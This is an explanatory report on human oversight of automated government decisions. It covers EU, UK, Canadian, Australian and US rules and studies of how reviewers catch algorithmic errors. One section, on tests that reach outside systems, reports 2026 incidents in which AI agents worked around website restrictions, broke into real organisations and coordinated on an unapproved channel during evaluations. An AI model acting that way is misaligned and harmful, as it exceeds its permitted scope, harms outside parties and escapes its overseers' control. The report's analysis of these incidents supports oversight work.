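Regulators answer that token involvement does not count. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities warned that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office also says that "human input needs to be meaningful". Wilson and colleagues quote this phrase and object that organisations rarely make clear how they achieve it. The objection is a good one, because an applicant who is refused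 can't see whether the official spent ten minutes or two seconds on the file. An agency that relies on human involvement should therefore keep evidence of it, such as the time spent on each file and the reasons reviewers gave.

### How the SCHUFA ruling narrowed the escape

In December 2023, the Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid the rules on automated decisions by having a person sign off on them. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score, and SCHUFA would explain only in general terms. It argued that the lender made the decision.

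The Court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise SCHUFA would have no duty to explain its score under the rules on automated decisions, and the lender would usually be unable to explain it, which would leave a gap in the law. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so the person affected does not have to object before it applies.

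The same reasoning could apply to the benefits office if its reviewers accept nearly every flag. But the Court did not say how heavy the reliance must be, and its case concerned two separate companies, whereas the benefits office both runs the model and issues the refusals. An agency would be rash to count on that difference, because the Court aimed to stop organisations from getting round Article 22. The Commission proposed rewording the article in November 2025, so officials should check the current text.

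### The United Kingdom's test of meaningful involvement

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as based solely on automated processing "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". An official who clicks to approve a decision without considering the case therefore doesn't take it outside the rules. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. That should make an agency cautious about a model like the benefits office's, which profiles every applicant.

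The Act doesn't list what a reviewer must know or be able to change. Ministers can make regulations that specify when human involvement is or isn't meaningful, and these could tighten or loosen the test.

In the UK, an agency may generally automate significant decisions if it tells people about them and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, so decisions about disability benefits would be harder to automate than decisions about parking permits. UK law is stricter than the wording of the GDPR about what counts as human involvement, but it requires that involvement before a decision less often.

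### Canada's impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making avoids the problem with "solely" because it covers systems that assist an official's judgement as well as those that replace it. A department therefore can't avoid the directive's requirements by adding a reviewer. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that sets management rules for federal departments, issued the directive in 2019 and revised it in June 2025. The directive applies to systems in production but not to those in test environments.

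A department must first complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the system, its data and the decisions it affects. The score places the system at one of four levels:

| Level | Score | Likely effect of the decision | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; brief and reversible | The system alone |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | The system alone |
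| III | 51–75% | High; hard to reverse | A human must make the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high; irreversible | A human must make the final decision |

This is clearer for officials than a requirement for "suitable" or "proportionate" oversight, but much depends on the score, which the department calculates from its own answers. A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for reducing risk gets a 15% deduction from its impact score. With that deduction, a benefits office that scored 55% would drop from Level III to Level II, and the directive would no longer require a human to make the final decision on a refusal. The deduction rewards good preparation, such as consulting experts and testing data, but these steps don't make a wrongful refusal any less harmful to the person who receives it.

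Departments must publish their results, so an outsider can check the answers and challenge a low score. They must also explain the decision to people and tell them how to contest it. A department that breaks the directive may face measures from the Treasury Board, and an applicant can ask a court to review the decision.

### Australia's policy for government AI

Australian federal agencies follow the Policy for the responsible use of AI in government, issued by the Digital Transformation Agency, which sets the government's digital standards. The second version took effect on 15 December 2025 and phases in its newer duties, so an agency needs to check which already apply. The policy does not cover the defence portfolio or the national intelligence community.

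The policy focuses on who is responsible. Each agency must appoint accountable officials, publish a statement on how it uses AI and train its staff. The second version adds a named owner for each covered use, an internal register and an impact assessment. In the terms used for the benefits office, this is mostly human oversight *over* the loop. The office would have to name an owner for its model and assess the risks, but the policy sets no level of impact at which a person must make the final decision.

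A person who is wrongly refused a benefit would instead rely on ordinary administrative law. They could ask for an internal review and then go to a tribunal, which can replace the decision with its own.

### How the rules compare

| Rule | Who must oversee | With what powers | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (benefits decisions from December 2027) | Trained, competent people whom the agency assigns | To override the output and stop the system | Orders to correct or withdraw the system; fines on agencies vary by country |
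| GDPR, Article 22 | Someone able to intervene in a permitted automated decision | To reconsider and change the decision | Regulator's orders and compensation; fines on agencies vary by country |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Someone able to intervene when the person affected asks | To reconsider and change the decision | Regulator's reprimands, orders or fines; compensation |
| Canada's directive | An official, at Levels III and IV | To make the final decision | Treasury Board measures; court review of the decision |
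| Australia's policy | Accountable officials and the owner of each covered use | To manage the system's risks; no set power over single cases | No penalty in the policy; ordinary review and appeal of the decision |

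## Deciding whether a system still in development needs oversight

Most rules on human oversight take full effect only when an agency puts an AI system into regular use. By then, the invented benefits office might have spent a year choosing data, signing a contract with a supplier, testing the model and piloting it on applicants. Whether that work needs oversight depends on what could go wrong during the year and which mistakes the office could still correct afterwards. There are several reasons to start oversight early, though they rarely all apply to the same project.

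### Early choices limit what reviewers can do

Reviewers must work with the system the developers built. Developers first choose a target, the outcome that the model learns to predict. Suppose the benefits office's developers use past refusals as the target. Some of those refusals were mistakes, so the model learns to repeat them. If testers compare the model's output with the same records, they will count each repeated mistake as a correct answer. A reviewer looking at one file could hardly discover this. The office could avoid the problem by asking experienced caseworkers to decide a sample of old applications again and using their decisions to train and test the model.

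The choice of data matters in a similar way. If few past applicants had irregular earnings, the model has few such cases to learn from and is likely to get more of them wrong.

Developers also set the threshold score above which the model flags an application, which affects how much time reviewers have for each one. If a lower threshold doubled the number of flags to 2,000 a month, the same staff would have half as much time per application. The design of the reviewers' screen determines what evidence they see behind a flag and whether they can change the result themselves.

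This argument is strongest for the target and the data, because changing either means training and testing the model again. It is weaker for the threshold, which developers can often change without retraining. How hard it is to change the screen depends on who controls the software. Early oversight can't replace later checks, because some faults appear only in regular use, for instance when a new kind of job changes how people earn their income. Early oversight is most useful for the few decisions that would be hard to reverse.

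### Contracts make late changes expensive

OMB advises US federal agencies to consider contract terms that prevent vendor lock-in, where changing suppliers becomes too costly or difficult. It also tells them to keep sufficient rights to government data and to any improvements a supplier makes to it.

The contract should also provide access for testing. OMB accepts tests that the supplier runs on an agency's evaluation data, but a supplier has less reason to cooperate once it has won the contract.

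Suppose the benefits office signs a three-year contract, launches the model and then finds that reviewers can't see which documents led to a flag. If the contract requires the system to show those documents, the supplier has to add the feature. Otherwise the office must pay for the change, manage without it or try to leave the contract.

Money already spent is a poor reason to continue a project, because the office can't recover it either way. But managers who argued for the project may find it hard to admit that it failed, which is one reason to have somebody else decide whether it goes ahead.

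The argument is weaker for a standard product that the agency can cancel at a month's notice. Early approval can also backfire, because staff may later cite it as proof that someone has already judged the system safe. An approval should therefore cover only the next stage of work.

### Pilots affect real people

Suppose the benefits office pilots its model on a tenth of its applications, or 1,000 a month. At the usual error rate, the model flags 100 of those applicants, 20 of them wrongly. Over six months, 120 people would face a wrongful refusal unless a reviewer caught the mistake. Losing a month's rent money is just as serious for someone in a pilot as for someone assessed after full rollout. The risk to each person may be higher in a pilot, because the reviewers are new to the tool and nobody yet knows how well it works on current cases.

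The office could avoid most of this harm at first by running the model in "shadow mode". The model would process real applications, but caseworkers would decide them without seeing its flags, and the project team would compare the results afterwards. But shadow mode still uses personal data, and it can't show how reviewers behave when they see a flag. The office would eventually need a live pilot to learn that.

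This argument for supervising pilots is hard to rebut, but it shouldn't discourage agencies from running them. If pilots became too much trouble, the office might launch the model for everyone at once and wrongly flag 200 people in the first month instead of 20.

### Tests can reach outside systems

Several incidents in 2026 showed that testing an AI agent that can reach outside websites and software can harm people even when the test involves no applicants. The agents belonged to AI laboratories rather than government agencies, although a government body ran one of the tests.

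Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude acted on real websites in unintended ways. In some, Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, or worked around a restriction to reach data. US federal, state and local agencies ran some of the websites. Anthropic notified those agencies and described the real-world impact as minimal. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

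In a more serious case, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) how the agents coordinated the break-in over several days on a message board that OpenAI had not approved.

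That incident led Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own evaluation runs, looking for models that had reached the internet from test environments that should have had no access to it. According to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, the company found three incidents in which its models had compromised real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic announced them at the end of July, so it took months to discover them.

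Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately turned on internet access, which was then its standard practice for such tests but no longer is. The model also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally released models.

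These cases have little bearing on a model like the benefits office's, which reads an application and returns a flag. That model cannot submit a form on someone else's website, and the figure of 9 runs in 43 comes from a hacking exercise. The incidents matter more to an agency that plans to test an AI agent with a web browser, an email account or a password to a live database. Such a test needs someone who can cut the connection and someone to read the logs. The agency should also check for itself that a supposedly isolated test environment is isolated.

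### The case against covering development

Oversight takes staff time, and agencies abandon many projects before anyone uses them. Suppose the benefits office tries ten ideas a year and drops eight. If every idea needed an 80-hour impact assessment at the start, staff would spend 800 hours on assessments, 640 of them on projects that never went live. Few people in an agency can do this work well, and they would probably have less time to check systems already in use.

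Requiring approval also slows experiments. A developer who must wait six weeks to try a model on invented data may give up, or may run the experiment without telling anyone, which would leave the agency knowing less than it did before it required approval. OMB likewise tells agencies to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks" and to keep risk management "proportionate to the anticipated risk" of a system's intended use.

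An early assessment can also be mostly guesswork, because nobody can measure a model's errors before the model exists. If the system later changes, a long document about the earlier version may mislead readers.

A live pilot or an agent with internet access can do significant harm before launch. Real case files are also at risk from the day developers receive them, because a supplier might keep them or a careless employee might leak them. Some decisions made during development, such as a badly chosen target, cause harm only after launch. Opponents of early oversight also argue that a system does little harm before launch, and they are right about an experiment that uses invented data on an isolated computer.

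These objections are a good case against demanding the same paperwork from every project on its first day, but a much weaker one against oversight that grows with a system's exposure, meaning the data it uses, the people it can affect and the outside systems it can reach at its current stage. If the benefits office spent one hour recording each of its ten ideas and fully assessed only the two that went ahead, it would need 170 hours instead of the 800 needed to fully assess all ten.

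The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to notice when exposure changes. A team that starts with invented data may ask for a few real files to improve its results, and nobody on the team has much reason to report that the project now carries more risk. The agency can address this by tying oversight to permissions it already controls. Developers would need approval before they can access case files or connect to a live network, and before anyone signs a contract.

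### Where each rule starts

**United States.** OMB's memorandum M-25-21 covers AI in development, except basic and applied research that doesn't aim to develop a particular application for an agency. It would therefore cover the benefits office's model while developers were still building it. But the memo's minimum practices for high-impact AI let the agency finish testing and the impact assessment any time before deployment, which may be long after it chose the target and signed the contract.

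A pilot is exempt from the minimum practices if it meets four conditions:

1. It is limited in scale and duration.
2. The agency's chief AI officer has certified that it may go ahead, and the agency tracks the certification centrally.
3. When possible, people who may interact with the AI can opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed decision.
4. The agency applies the minimum practices where practicable.

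OMB gives no figure for "limited". A six-month pilot on a tenth of applications would probably qualify, but an agency might argue that a year-long pilot in one large region does too. The fourth condition narrows the exemption. The benefits office already employs reviewers, so it would struggle to argue that having them check each flag in a pilot was impracticable.

Agencies must publish summaries of their waivers, but the memo has no similar requirement for pilot certifications. An outsider who hears that a system is "only a pilot" should ask for the certification and the planned end date, because the exemption doesn't apply without a certification.

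**European Union.** Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a system reaches the market or goes into service. This is compatible with Article 14's design rules. A supplier can build a prototype without a stop button, but once the high-risk rules apply, it can't sell the finished product without one. If it drops the project, it never has to comply, which answers the complaint about paperwork for abandoned projects. But the supplier risks discovering late that it must rebuild the system.

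The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act sets separate conditions for such tests of systems in its listed sensitive uses, including a test plan that the supervisory authority approves, informed consent from participants in most cases, and the ability to reverse or disregard the system's output. A pilot that doesn't meet these conditions can count as putting the system into service. Calling something a pilot therefore protects an EU agency less than it protects a US one.

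Canada's federal directive excludes test environments, so the benefits office could run an offline test on thousands of old applications without following the directive, though privacy law would still apply. If real applicants were refused benefits during a live pilot, the office would have trouble arguing that the system was in a test environment. A cautious department would complete the directive's impact assessment before such a pilot, even if it still called the work a test in its project plan.

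The January 2024 policy from the New York State Office of Information Technology Services covers AI systems that state agencies develop, if their use could directly affect the public. Each covered system needs a named owner and a risk assessment. The agency's leadership, including its legal and operational heads and its ethics officer, should approve a new system before the agency adopts it.

The duties that would reveal errors start later. The owner must periodically check outputs only for "in-production" systems, and the state's inventory lists systems "in use". The policy does not specify whether a pilot is in production. A New York benefits office could have an owner and a risk assessment for its pilot but nobody with a clear duty to look at the results.

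One example in the policy's appendix does apply to work done before a system is in use. The example, listed as unacceptable, is entering personal information into an AI system that uses the information to build upon its model. An office would be doing this if it let a supplier's model learn from applicants' files during a trial. Officials should check these points against the June 2026 revision.

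The same two activities at the benefits office would therefore face quite different rules:

| Rule | Offline test on past applications | Live pilot on current applicants |
|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Covered, but the minimum practices need not be complete until deployment | Exempt from the minimum practices if it meets the four conditions |
| EU AI Act, once the high-risk rules apply | Outside the Act | Must meet the conditions for real-world testing or the full high-risk duties |
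| Canada's directive | Outside the directive | Probably covered, because it produces real decisions |
| New York's policy, 2024 text | Needs an owner and a risk assessment | Also needs periodic output checks if it counts as in production |

### Review before development: the US weapons directive

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive on autonomy in weapon systems, applies earlier than any of these, covering design, development, acquisition and testing as well as use in the field. According to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before its development and deployment, unless it meets specific exemptions.

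Oversight starts this early for the same reason as with the benefits office's choice of target, but far more is at stake. According to a letter from US Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), the directive's procedures ensure that weapons work as intended, operate within geographic limits, can be shut down and resist enemy manipulation. Engineers have to build in most of these features; for example, an operator can't add a way to stop an attack once the weapon is in the air.

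The directive shows that a large government department can adopt a rule requiring senior approval before development. However, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons have gone through review. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether early review has ever changed or stopped a weapon.

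The directive's future is also uncertain. In January 2026, the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy aimed at "accelerating America's military AI dominance". Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the department ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, and that the order implied a reassessment of earlier restraints.

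The strategy did not end the directive, because President Trump ordered an update to it five months later. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the order of 5 June 2026 gave the department 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, so anyone citing the 2023 text should first check the Pentagon's official list of directives for a newer version.

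Gallego warned that a rapid update could compress testing and disrupt rigorous reviews, putting troops and civilians at risk. He wrote a week after the order, before anyone could have seen a new text, so his letter is not evidence that the department weakened the rule. It does show what to check in a revised version, starting with whether senior officials must still review a weapon before its development.

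CSIS raises a different problem, how to define a weapon. It argues that the department should treat the software-driven "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system itself. Even a rule that takes effect before development won't cover a system whose developers don't consider it a weapon. Civilian agencies have the same problem when a project team calls its model an office tool.

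### A decision rule

Before each new test or stage, the system's owner can ask three questions:

1. **Does the system use real people's data?** If it does, someone outside the project should approve the purpose, the data and the target before developers receive any files.
2. **Can its output affect how the agency treats a real person?** If it can, the agency should oversee the system as if it were already in regular use. At the benefits office, a reviewer with the power to overturn a flag would check each one before a refusal went out.
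3. **Can it send information to, or change anything on, a system outside the test?** If it can, someone with the means to cut the connection should watch the test, and the agency should keep and read the logs.

A project with two yes answers needs both sets of safeguards. If all three answers are no, an entry in the agency's AI inventory with a named owner is enough for now. The exception is a contract for a system that will help make decisions about people, which someone outside the project should check before the agency signs it, even if the supplier has so far demonstrated the system only with invented applicants.

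For the benefits office, the answer is yes only to the first question in a shadow test on current applications, and to the first two in a live pilot. If the office later gave an AI agent an email account to ask employers to confirm applicants' earnings, all three answers would be yes, and the office would need someone watching the agent from its first message.

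## How often human reviewers catch a system's errors

If a reviewer checks every flag in the invented benefits office, 200 qualified applicants a month depend on that person noticing that the model is wrong. Studies of how well people do this, both in real agencies and in experiments, have found widely varying results. Clerks in Polish job centres changed less than 1% of a computer's decisions, while child-welfare screeners in Pennsylvania rejected 43% of the flags that a technical fault had raised by mistake.

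### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other papers from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a computer, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. None of the seven defined "meaningful" precisely, though New York's LOADinG Act, since repealed, later did.

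The first of Green's two claims is that people can't reliably do what these policies require. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff do, and then ask the same staff to correct it. Judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one, especially if nobody can see how the algorithm reached it.

This reasoning is most convincing for forecasts, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. It is weaker when the reviewer can look up the answer. A benefits reviewer can see from a payslip that earnings are below the limit without being better than the model at making predictions.

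Green's second claim is that requiring human oversight makes flawed systems look safe and shifts the blame for their mistakes. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed its operators, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet by Green's account, the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for jobseekers as objective and precise, but when critics objected, the service called it a mere "second opinion" that staff would review.

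These cases show that leaders can use reviewers to shield themselves from criticism, but not that requiring human review leads agencies to adopt more bad systems. Detroit might have bought face matching without such a rule. Green also defines human oversight narrowly, as human judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a result, so his criticism applies to people who review single cases, not to those who monitor a system's overall results or decide whether to keep it.

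### Three ways for a reviewer to fail

A reviewer can accept a wrong output, reject a right one, or override outputs in a biased pattern. In the benefits office, accepting a wrong flag denies money to someone who qualifies, and rejecting a right one pays someone who doesn't. A biased reviewer might override flags on applicants who resemble the reviewer but accept flags on others with the same evidence.

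The override rate, the share of reviewed outputs that reviewers change or reject, doesn't show whether they changed or rejected the right ones. Suppose reviewers overturn 200 of the month's 1,000 flags. If they choose perfectly, they correct all 200 mistakes. If they choose at random, they will on average correct 40 mistakes, miss the other 160 and approve 160 people who don't qualify. The override rate is the same in both cases.

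### Accepting wrong outputs

Decades of research on automation bias, much of it about pilots and other operators of complex machinery, found that people make two kinds of mistake. They act on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, or they fail to act because the system gave no alert. Experts make both. According to Green, training can reduce the bias but doesn't eliminate it.

Police officers in London showed the same tendency with live face recognition. Green cites a 2020 study by Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, who found that officers judged the system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. The officers were doing their normal work and did not have to accept a match.

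Officials who handle large numbers of people may rarely intervene, as happened in Poland. From 2014, Polish job centres used a scoring system that put each unemployed person into one of three groups, which determined what help the person could apply for. The system used 24 pieces of information, some from an interview, and clerks could accept or change the result. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports early statistics in which clerks changed just under 1 in 100 results. Most clerks lacked the time to consider cases in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision.

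At that rate, the benefits office's reviewers would overturn fewer than 10 of 1,000 flags. Even if every flag they overturned was wrong, the office would still refuse more than 190 qualified applicants.

The Polish figure doesn't show how often clerks caught errors, because nobody knows how many of the profiles were wrong. Clerks could also influence a result before the computer produced it. They matched a person's answer about the main obstacle to finding work with one of 22 set options, and some adjusted profiles to suit what the unemployed person wanted. A clerk who did this would have had no reason to override the score afterwards. The clerks almost always accepted the system's results but had little confidence in it. In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. The government decided to scrap it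 by December 2019.

Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska later studied the same system using mixed methods. A seminar notice from the Austrian Academy of Sciences describes evidence from this research that front-line staff relied too much on the algorithm. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues that earlier research focused on the limits of human thinking and neglected caseworkers' working conditions. The study found that policy, organisational, professional and technological factors all affected how well staff could oversee the system. If so, an agency that only warns its reviewers about automation bias leaves most causes of poor oversight in place.

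Practice may not solve the problem either. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine describe an experiment in which people used an algorithm over several rounds and received an explanation of how it worked, but did not learn to disregard its poor recommendations. Green cites other experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. If a wrong flag comes with a plausible reason, a reviewer can be less likely to open the file.

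In three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found no automation bias. They gave participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, and varied whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. In the first experiment, the 605 participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The result held in a second experiment with 904 participants and a third with 1,345 civil servants.

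This is good evidence that people don't give algorithms special deference in that kind of task. It is weaker evidence that they catch mistakes, because people can defer too much to both algorithms and experts. If an agency replaces a trusted adviser's recommendations with a computer's, staff who didn't check the adviser's may not check the computer's either.

### Rejecting right outputs

People also disregard good advice, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. Green cites studies from several US jurisdictions in which judges often overrode a risk tool's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which kept more people in jail. The judges had full authority to disagree and used it, as most oversight policies prescribe, but Green concludes that they mostly made outcomes worse. That conclusion depends partly on how one weighs needless detentions against crimes that released defendants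 might commit.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest experiments on reviewers, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). The 1,411 participants were human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or played a game in which they could repay money lent to them. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

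About a third of the professionals decided without AI help. The others saw recommendations from one of two AI systems, a "generic" one that took gender and nationality into account or a "fair" one that did not. Both systems graded each applicant and showed how much each characteristic had contributed to the grade.

Most participants would have earned more by always following the AI, yet many ignored it. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Participants with AI advice therefore earned no more than those without it.

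The type of task may help explain why some studies find that people trust algorithms too much and others find that they trust them too little. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, point out that research on automation bias has mostly involved diagnosis, where a person could in principle find the right answer, such as which part of a machine has failed. Research on algorithm aversion has mostly involved forecasts, such as how a student will perform. People tend to abandon a forecasting algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if their own forecasts are worse.

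The benefits office's work is closer to diagnosis than to prediction, because the applicant's income and circumstances are matters of record. Its managers should therefore worry first about reviewers accepting wrong flags. An agency that predicts who will find a job or commit a crime has more reason to also watch for reviewers rejecting correct predictions.

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a review for general readers, concludes that people working with AI rarely do better than the AI alone, and that reviewers sometimes introduce errors into correct outputs. But accuracy is only one reason to have a reviewer. A reviewer can also hear an applicant's explanation and notice circumstances that the model has no data on. Experiments that score only predictions don't measure these benefits.

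### Overriding in a biased pattern

In research that Green cites, judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a 2019 study of Kentucky bail decisions by Alex Albright, who traced a wider racial gap in detention to two causes. Judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black, and judges in whiter counties followed the tool more than judges elsewhere did. The difference between counties could have widened the gap even if each judge had treated Black and white defendants alike, so reviewing one judge's files would not reveal it.

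The Joint Research Centre's experiment tested whether people correct a biased AI. The researchers told participants that this generic AI used gender and nationality and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants still followed it as often as they followed the fair AI.

Professionals who decided alone favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. The bias against men disappeared among those who used the fair AI. Those who used the generic AI, which strongly favoured men, discriminated against women and Italians. EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the work for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination".

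The experiment supports that conclusion, but the researchers paid participants for picking applicants who performed well, not for treating applicants fairly, and the generic AI was somewhat better at predicting performance. An official with a legal duty not to discriminate might act differently. But participants interviewed afterwards saw their role as representing their employer's perspective and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and officials under pressure to meet a target may feel the same.

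Participants' own preferences also influenced their choices, but no more with an AI than without one. Gaudeul and colleagues had worried that people might use even a fair AI to discriminate more precisely, but found no sign of this.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for a subtler pattern they call selective adherence, in which people follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. In their second experiment, participants were more likely to accept a prediction that a teacher would perform poorly if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. It made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show the pattern. They took part shortly after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made them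 more alert, though it is not known how long such alertness lasts.

### The hotline screeners who caught errors

The best evidence that reviewers can catch mistakes comes from a technical fault. Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each case from 1 to 20, based on records of the family's contact with public services and the justice system. The tool labelled a case a "mandatory" investigation if the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough. Staff could still close the case, but only with a supervisor's approval.

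The county later discovered that the tool had been miscalculating some scores, mainly because database queries had wrongly returned zeros. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with what the screeners had seen and done. They studied 11,802 cases, after excluding calls that the law required the county to investigate and other cases where the screeners had no choice or no score.

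The screeners took the tool into account. They still investigated about 45% of cases overall, but they chose different ones. Among cases that the tool should have labelled mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58% before they had the tool to 71% afterwards.

The screeners also did not follow the tool blindly, and the clearest evidence is how they handled scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of cases whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low, a truly high-risk case was as likely to be investigated as one with the mandatory label. The visits supported the screeners' judgement, since social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores in the 11 to 15 range had been too low, and for 15%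 of the other investigated families in that range.

Screeners did less well with scores that were too high. They did not investigate 43% of the cases labelled mandatory by mistake, but they also did not investigate 34% of all cases labelled mandatory. Much of the apparent error-catching may therefore be a general willingness to close cases. Below the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that screeners corrected overestimates.

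This limits what the benefits office can conclude from the study. The office's 200 wrong flags resemble scores that are too high, because they lead the office to act against people who don't deserve it. If its reviewers caught wrong flags as often as the screeners caught wrong mandatory labels, they would catch 86 and wrongly refuse the other 114 applicants.

The comparison is rough, because some families with inflated scores may have needed a visit anyway. Screeners also had good reason to be cautious, as missing a child in danger is worse than making an unnecessary visit. Benefits reviewers may feel the opposite pressure if their managers worry more about overpayments than about wrongful refusals.

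The study found no evidence that screeners' willingness to follow the tool worsened racial disparities, and that willingness did not vary with the poverty of a family's neighbourhood. Biased overriding is therefore not inevitable, though it appeared among judges.

### What differed

De-Arteaga and colleagues could not change one condition at a time, so they could only suggest why the screeners did well. Their suggestions become more persuasive when set beside the conditions in the other studies:

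| | Hotline in Pennsylvania | Job centres in Poland | Hiring and lending experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer could check | The call and the family's full records | The interview and registration details | A few applicant details on the screen |
| Time | Enough to inspect the records | Too little to consider cases in detail | No caseload; 12 choices |
| Freedom to disagree | Yes, with a supervisor's approval for the highest scores | Yes on paper, but clerks feared repercussions | Complete, but pay depended on applicants' performance |
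| Skill without the tool | Staff had screened calls before it arrived | Varied between offices | Professionals doing an unfamiliar task |

The most important difference was probably that screeners could check the score against independent information. The fault put false zeros into the score but left the county's records intact, so a screener who opened the file could see earlier reports that were missing from the score. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had no comparable records to check.

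The hotline is a favourable test of human review because its errors came from wrong inputs, which a careful person could find. If a model had learned from mistaken refusals, the file would contain no such evidence.

Reviewers need time to use the information available to them. The Polish clerks met the people they were profiling and could have learned things that the 24 data points left out, but they rarely had time to act on anything they learned.

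Formal authority seems to matter less than how managers treat disagreement. Polish clerks could change a profile themselves but almost never did, while Allegheny's screeners closed a third of mandatory cases even though they needed a supervisor's approval. According to documents that Green quotes, the county publicly defended the tool by pointing to its workers' willingness to use their discretion. A clerk who expects trouble for an override is in a quite different position, even if the written rules give the clerk more authority.

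The screeners had also learned to judge cases before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff hired later will do as well. This is a serious concern for any agency, because in a few years most of its reviewers may never have decided a case without a model's advice.

The tool gave no explanation, and it is unclear whether one would have helped. A list of the inputs might have exposed the false zeros, or it might have led screeners to think they did not need to open the records.

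### Which findings apply to government work

The studies of hotline screeners, Polish clerks, London police and US judges deserve the most weight, because the officials were making decisions about real people. But the researchers rarely know the right answer in every case. If a judge detains someone, for example, nobody can learn whether that person would have returned to court.

In an experiment, researchers know the correct answers, but the conditions are artificial. The Dutch civil servants judged an invented case, and the Joint Research Centre's participants were experienced private-sector professionals with a few euros at stake. These experiments are better evidence of the direction of people's bias than of how often a particular agency's reviewers will be wrong.

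Much of the research behind Green's first claim is further removed from officials' work. It includes experiments in which members of the public, often recruited through websites that pay for small tasks, tried to predict outcomes with an algorithm's help. These participants have no training in the work, no applicant to answer to and no backlog. According to the research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, accountability to others reduces automation bias, while time pressure increases it. Officials could therefore do better or worse than the participants, so a percentage from an online experiment isn't a reliable estimate for an agency's business case. Researchers are still comparing the two groups. *What is Human in Judgment?*, from 2026, compares participants from the US Military Academy with the general public.

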